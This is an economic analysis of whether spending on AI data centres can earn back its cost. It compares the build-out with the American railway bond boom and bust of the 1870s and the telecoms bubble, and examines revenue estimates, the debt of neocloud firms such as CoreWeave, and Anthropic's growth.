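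Appenzeller's argument was more persuasive when the sums were smaller. Even after Cahn's two doublings, the revenue required in 2023 was only 4% of the world's technology spending. Tunguz cites a forecast that this spending will reach $9tn in 2030. The $2.4tn to $3tn implied by Williams's comparison would be 27% to 33% of that total, so AI would need to draw on money now spent on wages or other things.

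Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (September 2025) estimates that the hidden revenue from generative AI was $50bn a quarter, or $200bn a year, across 20 large internet and cloud companies. The estimate covers cloud services, search and social media, and is meant to exclude the growth those businesses already had.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast those businesses would have grown without AI, which no one can observe. Synergy reports that revenue from these services grew by an average of 18% a year for two years, reaching $301bn in the second quarter of 2025, from about $216bn a quarter two years earlier. If AI accounts for $50bn of the increase, the services would have grown by about 8% a year without it. If they would have grown by 12% a year, AI's contribution falls to about $30bn a quarter.

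Synergy's own figures give some reason for doubt. The same revenue doubled between early 2021 and mid-2025, or nearly 18% growth a year, so it grew about as fast before the AI boom as during it. An extra $200bn a year might have made growth visibly faster. Synergy could still be right, because the pandemic had lifted online spending and growth might have slowed sharply without AI.

Companies can measure some of the effect by showing one group of users advertisements chosen by the new model and another group advertisements chosen by the old one. Meta can use such a test to establish that AI raises its sales, but not to find out how much of the extra money advertisers have moved from Google. Money moved from Google would add nothing to the hyperscalers' combined revenue.

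Bernstein and Cummings seem to count AI revenue broadly. They put the requirement for 2030 at five to six times current revenue, which implies that AI already brings in about $500bn a year. Estimates of AI revenue for 2026 therefore run from $100bn, the bottom of Tunguz's range, to $500bn. Cahn's $3tn for the equipment bought since ChatGPT appeared is a fairer comparison for these figures than the cost of data centres that companies will not build until 2030. It comes to roughly $600bn a year if the equipment lasts five years. On that basis, the revenue gap in 2026 is between $100bn and $500bn, and most of the uncertainty is about how much advertising and cloud revenue to credit to AI.

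## Can investors lose money on a technology that works?

In Unhedged's *Are AI stocks the new railroad bonds?* (5 May 2026), Wigglesworth argues that AI could change the economy and still lose money for many of the people who paid for it. He compares it to America's railways, which let Californians buy lobster from Maine and, in his view, turned the United States into a single country. Many of the bondholders who financed them lost heavily. He suspects that AI investors will also lose "an ungodly amount of money" at some point, but hopes that in 20 years people will think the build-out was worthwhile for the world.

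### How useful railways ruined their lenders

A useful railway can bankrupt its owners if competition lowers prices so much that customers get most of the benefit. Suppose a line costs $10m to build, all of it borrowed at 7%, so the company owes $700,000 a year in interest. At first it earns $1m a year after running costs. Then a second line opens between the same towns, prices fall and earnings drop to $400,000. The company defaults, and its lenders lose half their money when a new owner buys the line for $5m. The new owner earns 8% a year on that investment, and farmers pay less to ship their grain than they did before the second line opened.

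Something similar happened with American railways in the early 1870s. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes companies duplicating one another's lines and laying track through thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100m for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14m. He kept construction going with his bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time.

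Wigglesworth traces the crisis to a crash in Austria, which forced European investors to sell American railway bonds to cover their losses. Cooke's bank closed on 18 September 1873, and within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. *Corporate bond default risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2011) puts defaults from 1873 to 1875 at 36% of the par value of all American corporate bonds. Par value is the amount a bond promises to repay, so losses were smaller where bondholders recovered some of their money.

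Later investors often did better because they paid less. The Northern Pacific eventually finished its line after several bankruptcies and became part of BNSF, which Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway bought in 2009. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s followed a similar course, according to Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial speculation interviewed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*. Between 1845 and 1850, canal shares did better than railway shares, even though railways were taking the canals' business. People who bought railway shares in 1850, after the bust, did well.

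### Was the railway boom ten times bigger?

Wigglesworth said on the podcast that American railways had issued $5bn to $6bn of bonds. Relative to the size of the economy, that equals about $10tn today, or a third of GDP. Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers would spend perhaps $1tn on data centres by 2027, so he concluded that the railway boom was about ten times bigger.

The railway figure is plausible if it counts every bond ever issued. In Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Everything flows from bonds*, an interview about his 2026 book *A Fabulous Debt*, Wigglesworth says the railways had issued that much by 1890. The amount outstanding was lower, because companies had repaid some bonds and defaulted on others. Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States* puts it at $1.5bn in 1871, and FRED's *Bonds Outstanding, Straight Corporate, Par Value, Railroads for United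 States* shows it was still only $4.7bn at the start of 1900.

Ahamed's history supports the rough scale. He estimates that railway construction averaged 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, or about half a year's GDP in total. Bonds financed more than three-quarters of it, or at least 38% of a year's GDP. Because the economy was growing, the bonds would be a smaller share of 1890's GDP, and a third is a reasonable estimate.

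The AI side of the comparison is much weaker because it covers only a few years of spending, against decades of bond issuance. It was also out of date, since the four largest companies' spending from the start of 2025 will pass $1tn by the end of 2026. If Morgan Stanley meant $1tn in 2027 alone, the mismatch in time periods is worse. JPMorgan's forecast of $5.5tn between 2026 and 2030 gives a fairer comparison.

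| Basis of comparison | Railways | AI | Railways relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigglesworth's figures | $10tn of bonds, in today's terms | $1tn of spending by 2027 | 10 times |
| Railway bonds against all AI spending to 2030 | $10tn | $5.5tn | 1.8 times |
| Debt only, to 2030 | $10tn | $4.1tn | 2.4 times |
| Average yearly spending as a share of GDP | 2.5% | about 3.4%, if GDP averages $32tn | 0.7 times |

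The railway boom was therefore about twice as large in total, but AI spending is concentrated in fewer years. If JPMorgan is right, the industry will spend a larger share of GDP each year than the railways did on average, though less than the nearly 5% they reached at their peak. The forecast probably includes some data centres outside the United States, and excluding them would lower AI's share. In the Crisil Coalition Greenwich interview, Wigglesworth compares the $10tn with "a few trillion dollars' worth" of AI-related bonds, a less lopsided comparison than the one he makes on the podcast.

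Converting old sums into modern money can mislead even a specialist. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* quotes Ahamed's book *1873*, which multiplies railway-era sums by 1,200, so $500m a year of railway bonds becomes $600bn today, or about 2% of American GDP. But in his article, Ahamed puts construction spending of $400m a year at nearly 5% of GDP, which would be about $1.5tn today. The percentages of GDP are safer because they need no conversion.

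### What a bust would leave behind

Wigglesworth argued that "the optimal level of bubbles" is not zero, because people have to lose their senses to build on such a scale. The economic argument for this is sound. Suppose a railway costs $100m and brings its owners $80m and everyone else $50m. Society would gain $30m, but no sensible investor would build it, because the owners would lose $20m. Investors caught up in a mania would build it anyway.

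Robert Armstrong, the FT columnist who appeared with Wigglesworth, gave the example of the telecoms bubble, which left behind fibre-optic cable that people still use. He asked whether data centres would be as durable. He was sure they would be productive but unsure how fast they would lose value.

American telecoms companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their networks after a 1996 change in the law, according to Walsh (2026) in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*. When the bust came, their shareholders lost roughly $2tn and half a million people lost their jobs. But unused cable costs little to leave in the ground, and engineers can send more data through old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips, by contrast, lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and Walsh predicts that a data-centre bust would leave behind expensive sheds, scrap metal and electricity bills.

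That is too harsh, because chips account for only about half the cost. At that split, about $2.75tn of JPMorgan's $5.5tn would go on buildings, cooling and power equipment. A building lasts for decades, although Storm points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips may need a new data centre because they use more power and cooling than earlier ones. A site's grid connection may be its most valuable part, since other businesses also need electricity and may have to wait years for it.

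Wigglesworth said that even if AI disappoints, the gas turbines and renewable power built for it will still be useful. A turbine can supply homes and factories as easily as chips, provided it is connected to the grid. Power plants take much longer to build than data centres, though, so if a bust came in 2027 or 2028, companies would already own the chips but could still cancel many of the power plants. The public would then be left with fewer lasting assets than Wigglesworth hopes.

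The chips would still have some value then, because their owners, or whoever bought them from a bankrupt company, could rent them out cheaply. That would help universities, small software firms and large companies that had avoided building their own AI capacity. Armstrong mentioned Apple, which prefers to rent it. But this benefit would last only a few years, whereas people have used some railway routes for 150 years.

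Lenders seem to doubt that chips hold their value. Stratechery reports that Nvidia and six financial firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, announced plans to raise more than $500bn from outside investors for AI data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that buyers can easily put the equipment to other uses and that software updates extend its life. But Nvidia is backing as much as 25% of the financing against the equipment's residual value (what it will be worth later), which investors would not need if they fully believed Huang.

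### Which borrowers could survive

Wigglesworth said he was less worried than he would have been in 1872 because "vastly profitable companies" are doing much of the borrowing. These companies could lose every dollar they are putting into AI and, "for the most part", would not go bust.

His point still holds for the largest four, although they have less spare cash than they did. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus $9.1bn in the third quarter. Meta's was minus $2.1bn, and Amazon's was minus $42.4bn over 12 months. These deficits come from construction that the companies could slow down. Alphabet is spending about $50bn a quarter on capex, so its operations must be generating roughly $40bn. Long leases and guarantees would limit how fast the companies could cut back. Their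 older businesses would probably keep them solvent, but their shareholders could still lose a great deal.

Oracle has less protection. It has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and Ahamed thinks it may have to scale back its ambitions drastically. CoreWeave, the neocloud, has even less protection because it has no advertising or retail business to support its outstanding obligations. These total about $50bn, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*. On 14 October 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% and Oracle's fell 8.8% after a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields spread on social media.

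CoreWeave's bond prices suggest how worried lenders were. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that the company's notes paying 9.75% a year and maturing in 2031 fell to about 79 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would pay about $79, collect $9.75 a year and get $100 back in 2031, a yield of almost 16%. Investors demand that much only when they see a serious risk of default.

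Investors were much calmer about a CoreWeave loan with an investment-grade rating and a claim on collateral, which traded at about 99 cents on the dollar. A lender's safety therefore depends on the terms of its loan as well as on the borrower. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said its contracts "more than" supported its debts. In June CoreWeave had contracts for $104bn of revenue, but it also has to pay its running costs out of that money. Much of the revenue is due from Microsoft and Meta, which can pay, and from OpenAI, which depends on investors for funding.

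Other neoclouds were also having trouble raising money. Shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 32% on their debut, and Australia's Firmus shelved its share sale within three days.

Companies that can sell shares have an advantage over the railways. Stock markets were small in the 1870s, Ahamed explains, so railway companies had to rely on bonds and went bankrupt when their revenue dipped. A company that sells shares owes no interest on the money it raises. Alphabet announced in June 2026 that it would raise $85bn by selling shares, including $10bn from Berkshire Hathaway, and Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it went public in November. If AI disappoints, the buyers of those shares may lose as much as the railway bondholders did, but their losses will not force either company into bankruptcy.

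### Must the boom end in a crash?

The economist Servaas Storm draws on Wigglesworth's reporting of JPMorgan's figures and of the strain on the grid, but reaches a much more definite conclusion. He argues that the boom must end in a crash because customers will not pay enough, companies are borrowing to buy chips that soon become obsolete, suppliers cannot build the data centres and power connections in time, and larger models are bringing diminishing returns. Both accept that some useful technology and infrastructure will survive, but only Storm expects the costs to society to far outweigh the benefits.

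Anthropic's results are the strongest evidence against Storm's argument. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4bn a year earlier. Storm had stressed that only 5% of OpenAI's users paid for a subscription. He put this at about 4 million people, but 5% of the 800 million weekly users he cites is 40 million. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue not from subscriptions but by charging for tokens, the units of text and other data that a model processes.

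When customers pay by the token, longer queries bring in more revenue as well as adding costs. Storm notes that a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to around 22,000 by 2025, but he treats the increase as a cost that would overwhelm AI companies.

Storm also expected cheap Chinese models to force prices down. Price cuts and discounts did cost Anthropic about $600m of revenue between the second and third quarters, but that was about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had, and its revenue still rose by $5.4bn. His claim of diminishing returns also doesn't fit well with customers spending 12 times as much in a year.

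His point about construction delays partly undermines the others. If companies cannot build data centres quickly, they cannot waste as much money on them, and the scarcity supports the value of the chips they already have. Global Rift attributes Microsoft's healthy free cash flow of $18.6bn partly to the company building capacity more slowly than planned.

Anthropic's success does not rule out a crash. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it made an operating loss of $567m, largely because short-term computing was expensive. Its 15% operating margin excludes share-based pay and a charitable programme for employees. Nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two customers, according to Global Rift. It has also committed to spend $895bn, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, with most of it going to computing and infrastructure. OpenAI used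 up $3.7bn of cash in the first quarter, when its revenue was $5.7bn.

Storm wrote that "there is no world in which" the spending would pay off, and Anthropic's sales make that hard to defend. Wigglesworth's looser prediction of heavy losses at some point fits the evidence better, because it does not require demand to fail. Cooke ran out of people willing to lend even though plenty of people believed in railways.

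Storm also expects the crash to cause a recession. Its severity would depend on who held the debt. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises*, by Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, studied 150 years of American bond defaults and found that they did far less damage to the wider economy than banking crises. The crash of 1873 was both a default crisis and a banking crisis, because Cooke had put his depositors' money into a railway. Stratechery worries that the newest AI financing draws on insurance and pension funds. Unlike bank depositors, pension savers cannot all demand their money back in a week, so losses there would probably spread more slowly, though they would fall on people who had never chosen to invest in AI.
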